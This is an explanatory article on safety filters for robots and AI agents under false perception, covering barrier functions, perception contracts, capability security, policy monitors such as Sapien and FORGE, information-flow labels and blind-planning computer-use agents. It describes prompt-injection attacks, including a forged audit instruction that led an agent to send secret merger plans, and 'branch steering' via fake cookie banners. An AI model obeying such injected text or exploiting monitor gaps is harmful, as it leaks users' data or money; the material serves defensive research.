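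A newer version has worked on a real robot. In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) had a robot dog walk past two obstacles using only its own estimate of its position. That estimate understated the distance walked by up to 18 per cent, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. The robot avoided both obstacles in 7 of 10 runs with an ordinary barrier filter and in all 10 with the robust one.

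Ten runs are few, but the simulations gave a similar result. Across 1,000 simulated quadrotor flights with fairly high sensing error, 17.7 per cent were unsafe with the ordinary filter and none with the robust one. The average time to reach the goal rose only from 4.50 to 4.56 seconds. However, the robust filter uses a learned correction that has no formal guarantee. In the robot dog test, the researchers also set the error bound to cover the errors they knew about, so the result shows what a filter can do when the bound is correct but doesn't show how to find such a bound.

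The filter in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) can start from any ordinary barrier function, but its safety margin depends on settings that do not adapt to the size of the error. In the quadrotor simulations, 15.5 per cent of its flights were unsafe with one setting and 3.8 per cent with a more cautious one. In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) combine a filter with the kind of estimator that withstands a few sensors giving false readings. The estimator produces the states that could be true, and the filter looks for a safe command close to the intended one. They tested this combination on a drone.

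A filter that only allows commands that are safe in every possible state can leave a robot stuck. If the robot can't tell whether it is slightly to the left or right of the centre of a pillar ahead, some of its possible positions call for steering left and others for steering right. Rober and colleagues found that robots using this type of filter often dithered in front of the obstacle, and some runs ended without reaching the goal. Braking is easier because the same command is safe whatever the real gap is. How much error a filter can tolerate therefore depends partly on whether all the possible states call for the same action.

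### Perception contracts

A single error bound ε is crude, because a car in the middle of its lane can safely misjudge its position by more than a car at the edge can. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single bound with a perception contract, a logical rule that specifies which estimates are acceptable for each true position. An estimate is acceptable only if a controller that acts on it still keeps the vehicle safe.

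The contract divides the work between two teams. The control team proves that the vehicle stays safe as long as perception meets the contract. Nobody can prove that the perception software meets it, because there is no mathematical description of which images belong to which position, so the perception team has to check this by testing the software on images for which the true position is known.

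Astorga and colleagues tried this on a simulated lane-keeping vehicle, using 24,144 images. They divided the vehicle's positions and headings into 40 regions. In 30 regions, every image led to a safe action, and their program found a contract for each, even when the vehicle's speed could vary. In the other 10, some images led to unsafe actions. For instance, the neural network often failed when the vehicle was at the edge of the road and facing away from the centre, and the controller then drove it off the road. On new simulated drives, the contracts for the safe regions distinguished acceptable from unacceptable estimates about 99.9 per cent of the time. Some of the proofs were incomplete, because the researchers accepted a contract if their solver could find only spurious counterexamples.

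The control team had to account for perception error when choosing its safety rule. The first rule required the vehicle to move closer to the centre of the lane at every step, which is easy with perfect perception. But near the centre, a tiny error can put the estimated position on the wrong side of the centre line, so the controller steers away from the centre and breaks the rule. Astorga and colleagues had to relax the rule there. Designers who assume perfect perception can end up with a rule that no controller using a real camera could satisfy.

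Later work uses contracts to determine when a system is safe to operate. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) identifies conditions, such as a low sun, that could make an automatic landing unsafe. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) also addresses the effects of lighting and weather.

Checking a contract requires the true position, which a car on an ordinary road doesn't have. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) therefore learns the reverse relationship, from the perceived value to its possible error, so the controller can use it while driving. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a contract to infer the states that could have produced an observation, then applies a risk measure.

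### Bounds that fail under attack

Engineers usually measure an error bound on data like those used to train the perception software, but errors can become dangerous on other data. In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2025) trained a simulated model car to locate small round obstacles with its lidar. With an ordinary barrier filter, the car never hit one, but it crashed in 18 per cent of runs when larger squares, triangles and stars replaced them. A simulated robot dog with a camera had a collision rate of 2 per cent when the obstacle was a sphere and 97 per cent when it was a cube in fog. The ordinary filter had no error allowance, so these tests don't show how a fixed allowance would have performed.

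Yun and Azizan adjust the allowance continuously. On ordinary data, they find the largest ratio of actual error to a score for the software's uncertainty, then multiply each new score by that ratio. This eliminated collisions in both simulations, but the car got stuck in 3.9 per cent of runs with one uncertainty score and in 66.3 per cent with another. With the first score, the car avoided collisions even though the calculated range contained the true distance only about 21 per cent of the time, which is a reason not to treat a collision-free test record as evidence for the error bound.

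Unlike fog or an unfamiliar shape, an attacker can search for an input that produces both a large error and a low uncertainty score.

*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) calculates the bound for an attack directly. It assumes the attacker can change each number in the sensor data by at most a fixed amount. Software for verifying neural networks then finds limits on what the network could have reported without the attack, and the filter adds the network's normal error to those limits. In a simulation, an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s used a network that read tiny camera images, and had to stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. An attack on the images pushed the aircraft off the runway without the filter. With the filter, it stayed on, as did all 100,000 simulated paths that were consistent with the images.

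For part of the route, the range of possible positions extended past the edge of the runway. The aircraft was still safe because every position in the range required the same hard right turn.

The guarantee depends on the assumed strength of the attack. A laser shining into a camera can change the pixels by far more than a small fixed limit, and a convincing false sign can exceed that limit too. Rober and colleagues point out that attacks typically cause larger errors than noise does, and that above a certain error no measurement-robust barrier function exists. Their proof covers machines with a single control input, and the calculation becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows.

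### Objects that perception misses

All these methods assume that the estimate is close to the truth in some sense. If perception misses a person 7 metres ahead, the filter may use the distance to a wall 60 metres away, an error of 53 metres. A robot that allowed for errors that large would never move indoors.

In Ganiuly and colleagues' simulator, a car followed another on a highway. When the lead car disappeared from the following car's list of detected objects for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3 per cent of runs ended in a collision, compared with none under normal conditions. The controller treated the lead car as a new object when it reappeared, and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. The researchers altered the list directly instead of attacking a lidar, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an attacker could cause this error.

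They also inserted phantom obstacles, which caused emergency braking in 41.8 per cent of highway runs. Most of the phantoms that triggered braking lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Among other safeguards, they propose waiting until a detection has persisted before braking hard. This would filter out many phantoms but also delay braking for a real obstacle that had just appeared.

A second detector can look for obstacles the first one missed. In *Perception Simplex* (2022), a simpler obstacle detector with verifiable capabilities runs beside the main driving software. If the main software misses an obstacle and a collision is likely, a safety layer takes over and abandons the journey. This helps when the fault is in the main software, but if both detectors use the same spoofed lidar, both can miss the obstacle.

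*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann and Holzbach, 2026) instead trains a monitor to reject images in which a detector has probably missed somebody. In the images the monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5 per cent of the people, up from 64.3 per cent without the monitor, but it still missed about one person in seven.

A missed object has no useful distance, so another option is to limit how often objects are missed. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) limits the probability that a robot enters an unsafe area it has failed to detect. The calculation can count the worst situations, in which the vision model cannot make safe detections, as a separate small share of the risk. This is reasonable if such situations arise by chance, but an attacker would try to create them.

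### An error bound for a delivery record

Some of the facts a software agent relies on are numbers, and a check can allow for errors in them by adding a margin. If a stock record can be off by up to 5 boxes and a customer wants 20, the agent should accept the order only if the record shows at least 25.

No such allowance exists for a yes-or-no fact like whether a delivery arrived, which the agent often learns from someone who wants to be paid. A perception contract still makes sense here, because it specifies which mistakes the system can tolerate, and those don't have to be measured as distances. If the record might be false, the filter should allow only actions that are acceptable whether or not the delivery arrived. It should block paying the supplier $420 outright, but allow the agent to ask someone to check the stockroom or to put the money in an account that releases it once the delivery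 is confirmed. Like braking, these actions cause delay, so an agent that doubts every record will pay all its suppliers late.

A company could instead estimate how often its records are wrong. If 1 in 100 is false, each $420 payment carries an expected loss of $4.20. The estimate works for clerical mistakes, but a forger who can falsify one record can probably falsify many more, so the past error rate no longer applies.

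The company can also limit the total damage from false records. Suppose it counts its stock every Friday and lets the agent pay at most $1,000 between counts for deliveries that nobody has confirmed. Let h be $1,000 minus the unconfirmed payments so far. The filter allows a payment only if h would stay at or above zero. Two payments of $420 reduce h to $160, so a third has to wait until somebody counts the paper. The filter needs an accurate list of the agent's own payments and an accurate count on Friday, but it doesn't have to determine which delivery records are true.

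## What does limiting an agent's authority protect?

Much of computer security works like the company's $1,000 limit. The owner of a program decides in advance which files, accounts and tools it may use, whatever the program believes. Such limits now work fairly well against attackers who take over an AI agent. They do much less to stop an agent from acting on a false belief within its authority.

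### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The standard example of misused authority is much older than AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, with only minor details changed. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the computer can run.

1. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. It kept statistics there on how people used the programming language, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files in SYSX.
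2. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.
3. SYSX also contained BILL, the file with the company's billing information. A customer learned this name and gave it as the file for the debugging output.
4. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and let it overwrite the bills.

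Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority can misuse. Tymshare had given the compiler the right to write in SYSX, which it needed for the statistics. Each customer lent it the right to write wherever that customer could, which it needed for the debugging output. But a request to open a file contained only the file's name, so the compiler couldn't specify which permission to use.

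The obvious repairs don't work well. Restricting the compiler to the customer's own directory would block people who had good reason to put their output elsewhere. Banning writes to SYSX would block staff entitled to write there, and banning writes only to BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities. The compiler could then try to open BILL on the customer's authority, and the operating system would deny access. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and some authorities had nothing to do with files. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

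### Joining the name to the permission

Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that names an object and grants the right to use it in a given way. The compiler would permanently hold a capability for the statistics file. A customer who wanted debugging output would hand over a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. A customer with no right to write to BILL would have no write capability for it to hand over.

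Many operating systems use access lists instead. Each file has a list of users and what each may do with it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, explain that people often think the two methods are equivalent because both can be drawn from the same table, with a row for each user and a column for each file. An access list is a column, and a set of capabilities is a row.

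With access lists, a program that acts names an object, and the system checks whether the program has permission. The name can therefore come from one person and the permission from another, as happened with BILL. With capabilities, whoever names the object must also supply the permission.

Confusion is still possible. Miller and colleagues compare a careless program to someone who tries every key on a ring until one opens the door. Such a program could use Tymshare's key for a customer's purpose.

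AI agents are prone to this mistake because they often hold several permissions during one long task. Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, argues that capabilities prevent the classic confused deputy within a single step, but that the problem can return over a chain of steps, if an agent uses a permission it holds for one request to carry out another. Gallo's remedy is that each step may pass on only the authority it received, or less:

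Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the set of operations permitted at step i. If the original request did not include authority to pay anyone, no later step can make a payment, even if the agent holds the company's bank credentials for other work. The rule requires unforgeable evidence of which step caused which. Gallo assumes this evidence exists and leaves its construction to other work.

### A mail assistant that can reply to one person

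Suppose a user asks a mail assistant to answer a message from Alice. If the assistant has a general tool for sending email, a prompt injection could make it send private documents to a stranger. The mail program could instead give it only the capability to reply to Alice's message. The assistant would write the reply but could not choose the recipient. Even if it treated the injected instruction as genuine, it would have no way to email the stranger.

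The user may also want to withdraw the permission later. Miller and colleagues describe how to do this with a small forwarding program. The assistant holds a capability to the forwarder, which passes replies on to the mail system until the user tells the forwarder to stop.

This capability controls who receives the reply but not what the reply contains. If the assistant can also read the rest of the mailbox, a malicious message from Alice's account could cause it to send her the contents. The user should therefore also restrict what the assistant can read. Even then, if somebody has falsely told the assistant that a meeting is on Thursday, it can repeat the error to Alice without exceeding its authority.

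Capabilities also help only if the user grants the right one. A request to "reply to Bob" is ambiguous when the inbox contains messages from two Bobs, one of them an attacker. Computer-use agents have a visual version of this problem because they identify targets by screen position.

### A policy for each task

Current systems often enforce such limits with a monitor, a program outside the AI model that intercepts each tool call and compares it with a policy. Deceiving the model doesn't change the policy. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written for the US Air Force, gives three requirements for such a monitor. It must check every access, it must be safe from tampering, and its designers must be able to prove that it enforces the policy.

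Writing the policy is difficult because the same call can be right in one task and wrong in another. Sending money is appropriate if the user asked for a refund to be sent, but it is theft if the user asked only for an inbox summary. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a Google system in which a language model drafts a new policy for each task from the user's request and the available tools' documentation. The model does this before the agent reads any outside material, so a malicious email cannot influence the rules.

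A Sapien policy is a pattern of permitted tool calls with conditions attached. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the agent must first retrieve the list of invoices, and may then pay only Acme, and only an amount that appears in that list. Sapien tracks the agent's calls and their results. If a call doesn't fit the pattern, Sapien blocks it and sends the agent an explanation so it can try something else.

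Some requests can't have a complete policy at the start. If the user says "do the tasks on my to-do list", Sapien permits the agent to fetch the list and writes the rest of the policy afterwards. In one test, the to-do list arrived by email and required a reply. A simpler system, which only listed the tools the agent could use, withheld the email tool to prevent leaks, so the task failed. Sapien let the agent send email, but only to the person who had sent the list.

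Sapien asks a language model a narrow yes-or-no question when ordinary code can't check a condition, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. An attacker may be able to fool that model, but the fixed conditions on recipients and tools still apply.

When Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies, they assumed that the attacker fully controlled the agent and that every yes-or-no check by a language model returned the answer the attacker wanted. They then looked for any permitted sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal.

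On AgentDojo, a benchmark of short tasks such as banking and booking travel, Sapien's policies ruled out 93 to 95 per cent of 949 attacks, depending on the model. The simpler lists of permitted tools ruled out 83 to 87 per cent. Agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks with Sapien than without restrictions.

Toolathlon has longer tasks, and the researchers designed attacks on it that misuse the tools each task requires. In the full test, which used Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien stopped 65 per cent of 212 attacks and the tool lists stopped 32 per cent. Sapien's task success rate was within 4 per cent of the unrestricted agent's. The average task took 679 seconds with Sapien instead of 548. The delay was proportionally much larger on the short AgentDojo tasks, mainly because writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds.

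On both benchmarks, more than 80 per cent of the attacks that Sapien allowed depended on the meaning of some text. In one, the agent is asked to summarise interview feedback, and the attacker wants it to turn a rejection into a "strong hire". The agent uses the correct tool and writes to the correct file, so only the content is wrong. In others, the user tells the agent to follow instructions from a source that an attacker can edit. Most of the remaining attacks succeeded because a policy was looser than necessary, such as one that specified a folder but not the exact file, or because it let the agent read any web page.

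### Rules about what led to an action

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, take a different approach with a monitor called FORGE. People write its rules before the agent starts work, or check a language model's translation of rules they wrote in plain English. The rules are in Datalog, a logical language for querying databases. FORGE records every message, tool call and result, and links each one to the earlier events that may have influenced it. One of its rules amounts to this:

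Deny(a) if ExternalSend(a) and Tainted(a) and HasSecret(a)

The rule blocks an email to an outsider if both an untrusted document and a secret file may have influenced it. Taint spreads from each item to whatever it influences, so if an agent reads a malicious document, writes a note and later bases an email on the note, the email is tainted too.

In a small test with GPT-4.1-mini, a document falsely told the agent that it had to send secret merger plans to an outside address for an audit. When the only safeguard was an instruction not to leak secrets, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With FORGE, it never sent them and still completed the legitimate emails.

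The AgentDojo results show a larger trade-off. Palumbo and colleagues used GPT-4o and reminded it of the user's request after each batch of tool results. With the reminder alone, 14.1 per cent of attacks succeeded. Adding FORGE reduced this to 0.9 per cent, but the share of tasks completed when there were no attacks fell from 83.7 to 62.5 per cent. Most of the remaining attacks counted as successful were calls that FORGE had blocked, which the benchmark counted because the agent attempted them. In the others, about 0.2 per cent of all attacks, the attacker had changed the agent's final answer to the user. Neither FORGE nor Sapien checks that answer, because giving it involves no tool call. FORGE also misses actions that bypass the channels it monitors, such as code that opens its own network connection.

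These percentages aren't directly comparable to Sapien's because FORGE's test measured how often attacks worked on a real model, which resisted most of them by itself, while Sapien's test assumed that the model offered no resistance.

A monitor can also help an agent do its job. In simulated airline customer service, the average success rate of three models rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent with FORGE, although Gemini's fell slightly. When FORGE blocked a call that broke the airline's rules, the agent received the reason and could correct its mistake.

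### The goods that never came

Suppose the Acme invoice is for paper that never arrived. Sapien's policy allows the payment because the payee and the amount match the list. A better policy could require the agent to read the warehouse record first, and permit payment only if the record shows a delivery. This would stop an agent that forgot to check or obeyed an injected instruction to skip the check, but not one that had read a forged record.

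Both systems' assumptions exclude this problem. Sapien relies on tools behaving as documented. FORGE's guarantee requires "faithful observation", meaning the monitor must have a correct account of the agent's actions and what may have influenced them. This is perception integrity for a narrow set of facts, so FORGE can correctly record that the warehouse database returned "delivered" even when the stockroom is empty.

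The same gap appears in Gallo's formal definition of a confused deputy. Let Priv(U) be the operations a user U may perform, and Priv(D) those the deputy D may perform. D is confused about an operation o on a resource r if

(o, r) ∉ Priv(U) and (o, r) ∈ Priv(D)

and D performs the operation as a consequence of U's request. Apply this to a supplier and an agent that pays bills. The supplier may not take money from the company's account, the agent may, and the agent pays because the supplier sent an invoice. Read literally, the definition makes the agent a confused deputy every time it pays an invoice, even when the goods have arrived.

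One could avoid this result by treating the company's standing instruction to pay its bills as the request, and the invoice as information. Both the honest payment and the payment for the missing paper are then properly authorised. Under either reading, the two payments have the same status under the definition, because it doesn't depend on whether the paper arrived.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader test with four conditions. The agent must pursue an authorised goal, each action must serve that goal, instructions must come from authenticated sources, and information must flow only where permissions allow. The second condition comes closest to excluding the false delivery, since the company wanted to pay only for goods it had received. But whoever applies the test would have to know that the goods were missing.

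### Letting what an agent reads limit what it does

An agent can both act on a tool and form beliefs from it. A mailbox, for example, lets the agent send messages but also contains text written by strangers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that each tool call be evaluated using both the record of who gave the agent its authority and the record of where the content that prompted the call came from.

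Information-flow labels have long offered a way to do this. The best-known early version for integrity is the model that Biba set out in the 1977 MITRE report. The report lists false data alongside the misuse of functions as ways to sabotage a program, and one of its policies, the low-water mark, connects reading directly to writing. Every program s and every file o has an integrity level, il. When the program reads a file, its level becomes

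il′(s) = min(il(s), il(o))

It may write to a file only if the file's level is no higher than its own:

il(o) ≤ il(s)

Suppose a payment agent and the company's payment orders both have a high integrity level. When the agent reads a low-level email from an unknown sender, its own level drops and it can no longer write payment orders. It can still copy the email into a low-level file, but another agent that reads the copy will drop as well. MITRE proves that no chain of such steps can move information to a higher level.

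This arrangement doesn't fully separate perception from action, because what a program may do depends on what it has read. But the operating system needs only the email's label and a record that the program read it, so it doesn't have to check whether the email is true.

The report acknowledges that a program can lock itself out of its own work by reading one low-level file, and that the only remedy is to restart it. The stricter policy now usually called the Biba model fixes each program's level and forbids it to read anything lower. That prevents the lockout, but a high-level payment agent could then never read the stranger's email.

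### Labels for AI agents

Microsoft's FIDES labels the data an AI agent uses as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from a mixture counts as untrusted (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*). The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if it made the decision without exposure to untrusted data. A separate set of labels restricts who may receive confidential information.

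To avoid Biba's lockout, FIDES hides untrusted data from the model that plans the agent's actions. For instance, the planner receives a variable that stands for an email and can pass it to a tool without reading the text. It can also use a second, isolated model to extract something from the email. If the planner reads the email itself, FIDES treats its later decisions as untrusted. CaMeL, a related system, never lets the plan depend on untrusted data.

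In the original version of this two-model design, the planner could receive a restricted answer from the isolated model, such as a choice from a fixed list. A "yes" cannot contain an injected instruction, but it can still be false. For example, a forged email could lead the isolated model to answer "yes" when asked whether a paper had arrived, even though it had not.

Labels also track where a record came from, which is only a rough guide to whether it is true. For example, a company might trust its own warehouse system but not outside email, and its planner might read a delivery record directly before deciding whether to pay.

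| Source of the record | Did the paper arrive? | Label | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest warehouse clerk | Yes | Trusted | Allowed |
| Dishonest warehouse clerk | No | Trusted | Allowed |
| Genuine email from the courier | Yes | Untrusted | Blocked |
| Forged email | No | Untrusted | Blocked |

Unlike a limit on payees and amounts, labels can protect against false facts as well as false commands, as the forged email shows. But they don't protect against the dishonest clerk, and they block the courier's true email.

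### Endorsing outside information

The main objection to labels is that people want agents to use outside information, and a rule that treats all of it as dangerous prevents much useful work. The blocked courier's email is an example. Kolluri and colleagues report that earlier systems of this type completed up to 30 per cent fewer AgentDojo tasks. Palumbo and colleagues found a larger loss when they applied FIDES's rule to AgentDojo's standard GPT-4o agent, which completed 33.2 per cent of tasks, compared with 62.5 per cent under FORGE's own rules, with about the same security. This result applies only to the rule. FIDES as a whole also hides data, partly to avoid such losses.

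The usual reply is endorsement, in which a person or an automatic check examines untrusted data and relabels it as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues built this into Prudentia, a successor to FIDES. Prudentia's planner receives the labels and the rules, so it can avoid reading untrusted data that the task doesn't require. When the task does require untrusted data, the planner can ask the user to endorse it. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

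The researchers compared four agents on AgentDojo. The basic agent needed approval for every consequential action, and the others only for actions that broke the labelling rules. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged over five runs:

| Agent | Tasks completed without human help | Human interventions in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
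| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia required fewer interventions than FIDES (19.2 compared with 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks when human help was unlimited (73.2 compared with 75.7 per cent).

This is a fairer comparison than one between a labelled agent and an agent with no restrictions. If a company would otherwise require approval for every payment, labels reduce its staff's work. The reduction was greatest on WASP, a benchmark in which agents use simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Injections diverted the basic agent in 15 to 61 per cent of cases, depending on the model and site. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no human help. But the legitimate tasks were only to post a comment or vote for a post, so Prudentia never had to read what strangers had written.

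The figures are also based on an ideal human who approves every legitimate action and stops every malicious one. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that people who see too many requests start approving them without much thought. Endorsement reduces the number of requests but makes each mistake more harmful. If an attacker has added an eleventh task to the email, one careless approval covers that task too.

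An automatic check can be more selective. FORGE's rules let an agent act after reading untrusted material if the user asked for that kind of action and its target passes specific tests. A company could similarly let its agent use the amount on an emailed invoice if that amount matches the company's purchase order. But a match doesn't show that the supplier delivered anything, because the company wrote the order before delivery.

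To endorse the courier's email properly, somebody needs evidence from outside the email, such as a count of the boxes.

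## Can a computer-use agent plan without seeing the screen?

An agent that decides what to do before it reads anything from outside needs fewer endorsements, because an instruction hidden in the courier's email arrives too late to change the plan. Researchers first built such systems for agents that call named tools, and in 2026 they extended them to agents that click on a screen. This approach stops injected commands from adding steps. But a plan for using a screen must include many choices that depend on what the screen shows, and an attacker can influence those choices by faking what appears there.

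### Two models

Willison (2023) proposed the two-model design behind FIDES and CaMeL in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. An ordinary program, called the controller, connects the two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads outside content. The quarantined model reads outside content but has no tools. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email:

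1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as VAR1 and tells the model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

If the email contains an order to delete the whole mailbox, the quarantined model may try to follow it but has no tool for deleting anything. The privileged model has that tool but never receives the order. Willison still called the proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because a single programming mistake could let outside text reach the privileged model.

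The design also lets an attacker supply false values. Willison later discussed a request to send Bob a document that Bob had asked for at a meeting. If the quarantined model takes Bob's address from notes that an attacker has altered, the document goes to the wrong person even though the privileged model orders the right steps.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) addresses this problem by having a privileged model, the planner, turn the request into a complete program before the agent reads any outside content. An interpreter then runs the program. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), who built on CaMeL, explain that CaMeL also labels each value with its source and permitted readers, much as FIDES does, and checks the labels before a tool call. A rule can therefore stop a confidential document from going to an unauthorised address, even if the address came from the quarantined model.

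The fixed program provides control-flow integrity, which means untrusted data cannot add, remove or reorder its steps. This is one part of actuation integrity, and it holds even if everything the agent reads is false. A data-flow attack corrupts the values that the program uses as inputs or to choose between branches, without changing the program. The forged delivery record is such an attack. If the program pays the supplier whenever the record shows a delivery, the interpreter will make the payment as the program specifies.

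### Why screens are harder

A planner for a tool-calling agent can write most of its program without seeing any data, because each tool has a defined function and inputs. In a computer-use agent, a click specifies only a point on the screen. Depending on what is there, the same click could log the user in, delete a file or open an attacker's website.

This causes two problems. The planner cannot specify the coordinates without seeing the screen, and the system cannot check a click against a rule such as "never email this document to a stranger", because the click doesn't identify a document or a recipient. Ordinary computer-use agents solve the first problem by taking a new screenshot after each action, but this exposes the planner to whatever an attacker has put on the screen.

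### A plan with a branch for each possibility

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Foerster and colleagues kept the planner from seeing the screen. They observed that only a few possibilities usually matter at a given step, even though a screen can show almost anything. For example, the browser may be closed, a website may show a cookie banner, or a click may fail. The planner can write a branch for each possibility in advance.

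They instruct the planner to build its program from a repeated routine:

- **Observe.** A quarantined vision model describes the screen, or a tool extracts the text of the page.
- **Verify.** A quarantined language model compares this description with a statement that the planner wrote in advance, such as "the browser is open". The interpreter uses the true-or-false result to select a branch. (In the software, the result can also be "unknown".)
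- **Act.** The vision model finds the coordinates of a button or field from the planner's description of it, and the interpreter clicks or types there.

The planner writes all of these calls but never learns the answers. A plan for dealing with a cookie banner, simplified from the paper's examples, looks like this:

```
page = read_page()
clicked = false

if verify(page, "there is a cookie banner with a consent button"):
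    for each wording in ["accept all", "I agree", "dismiss"]:
        if not clicked:
            spot = find("cookie banner button: " + wording)
            if spot exists:
                click(spot)
                clicked = true

continue with the task
```

Foerster and colleagues compared plans for AgentDojo, the benchmark of short tool-calling tasks, with plans for OSWorld, in which agents use ordinary desktop programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. These are the averages per plan:

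| | AgentDojo | OSWorld without the routine | OSWorld with the routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a quarantined model's output | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

About half of the steps in the longest plans are fallbacks that go unused in any one run. But agents with the routine solved 35 of 60 OSWorld tasks within three attempts, compared with 11 for agents without it.

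The steps of some tasks are still hard to foresee. One task asks the agent to browse "the natural products database" and starts on drugs.com, where the right page is several links deep in a list of drug categories. A blind planner tends to leave the site and look for other databases that appeared in its training data. Foerster and colleagues had to add general advice to first explore the website that was already open. If the user asks the agent to carry out whatever a message says, such advice cannot help, because the planner cannot write the steps without reading the message.

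### How many tasks can a blind planner complete?

Foerster and colleagues report that their system retains up to 57 per cent of a frontier model's performance. They calculated this from the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved in one attempt without the protection. The protected version solved 62 of them in at least one of five attempts. It solved 31, or 28.4 per cent, on the first attempt.

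They also report an improvement of up to 19 per cent for small open-source models. This figure compares UI-TARS alone, which solved 60 tasks in one attempt, with the protected version, which solved 77 in up to three attempts. Another 30 OSWorld tasks, which the researchers could not score automatically, count as successes by default and raise the totals to 90 and 107, a difference of 19 per cent. In a single attempt at the 339 automatically scored tasks, the protected agent succeeded on 15.0 per cent, slightly below the 17.7 per cent for UI-TARS alone.

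Even the single-attempt comparison is not quite fair. GPT-5 appears to have written the plans for the protected agent, while UI-TARS, a much weaker model, had to do its own planning when run alone. The researchers also stopped the unprotected models after 15 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 37.7 per cent under this limit, but its published score with 50 steps was 58.1 per cent.

Allowing several attempts makes sense in a benchmark, where software resets the computer each time and recognises which one succeeded. In real use, a failed payment attempt might already have sent money to the wrong account.

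Two other teams ran the system and found much larger losses. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) used 36 OSWorld tasks in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*. Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) used 400 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, in *Secure-CUA*. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) instead tested COBRA, a successor that also plans in advance, in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*. They used a version of OSWorld that gives agents some named tools as well as the screen.

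| Test | Unprotected agent | Agent with a plan written in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues, UI-TARS, one attempt | 17.7% | 15.0% |
| Seip and colleagues | 58.3% | 8.3% |
| Choudhary and colleagues, average of three models | 55.12% | 13.17% |
| Zingrillo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5, five attempts | 51.0% | 38.8% |
| Zingrillo and colleagues, Kimi K2.5, five attempts | 42.1% | 25.5% |

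Seip and colleagues' 8.3 per cent is only three tasks, and they used their own software and settings. Choudhary and colleagues kept GPT-5 as the planner for the protected agent but gave the unprotected one newer models, such as Claude Opus 5. The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because the same model did all the work, with the same number of attempts, both with and without the protection. Going by those rows, planning in advance seems to make an agent fail a quarter to two-fifths of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Newer models have come out since, so none of these scores shows the best current performance.

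The loss may shrink as planners improve. When Foerster and colleagues tried nine planners on 17 tasks, with up to five attempts each, GPT-5 solved 12 and the others between 4 and 10. Changing the vision model had little effect. Zingrillo and colleagues also improved results by having the planner write five plans and merge them into one. With GPT-5 as planner and UI-TARS as the vision model, this raised the number of tasks solved on the first attempt from 78 to 105 out of 361.

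### Branch steering

A web page cannot insert instructions into a planner that doesn't see the screen, but it can still influence which part of the plan the agent carries out. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. The attacker uses false visual cues to send the agent down a branch that the planner wrote for a different situation.

In the main example, the attacker buys an advertisement on a website the agent will visit and makes it look like a cookie banner. The vision model gives the location of the fake banner's button, the interpreter clicks it, and the attacker's website opens. Every step was in the plan, so control-flow integrity held, but perception integrity failed because the vision model mistook the advertisement for a real cookie banner.

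Cookie banners are a convenient target because almost every plan for browsing the web deals with them, usually in similar words, so an attacker can guess this part of the plan without seeing the rest. If the first website refuses advertisements that link to suspicious pages, the attacker can link to a harmless website with laxer rules and put a second fake banner there. This works because the plan checks for cookie banners again on each new site, and the search covers whatever page is open.

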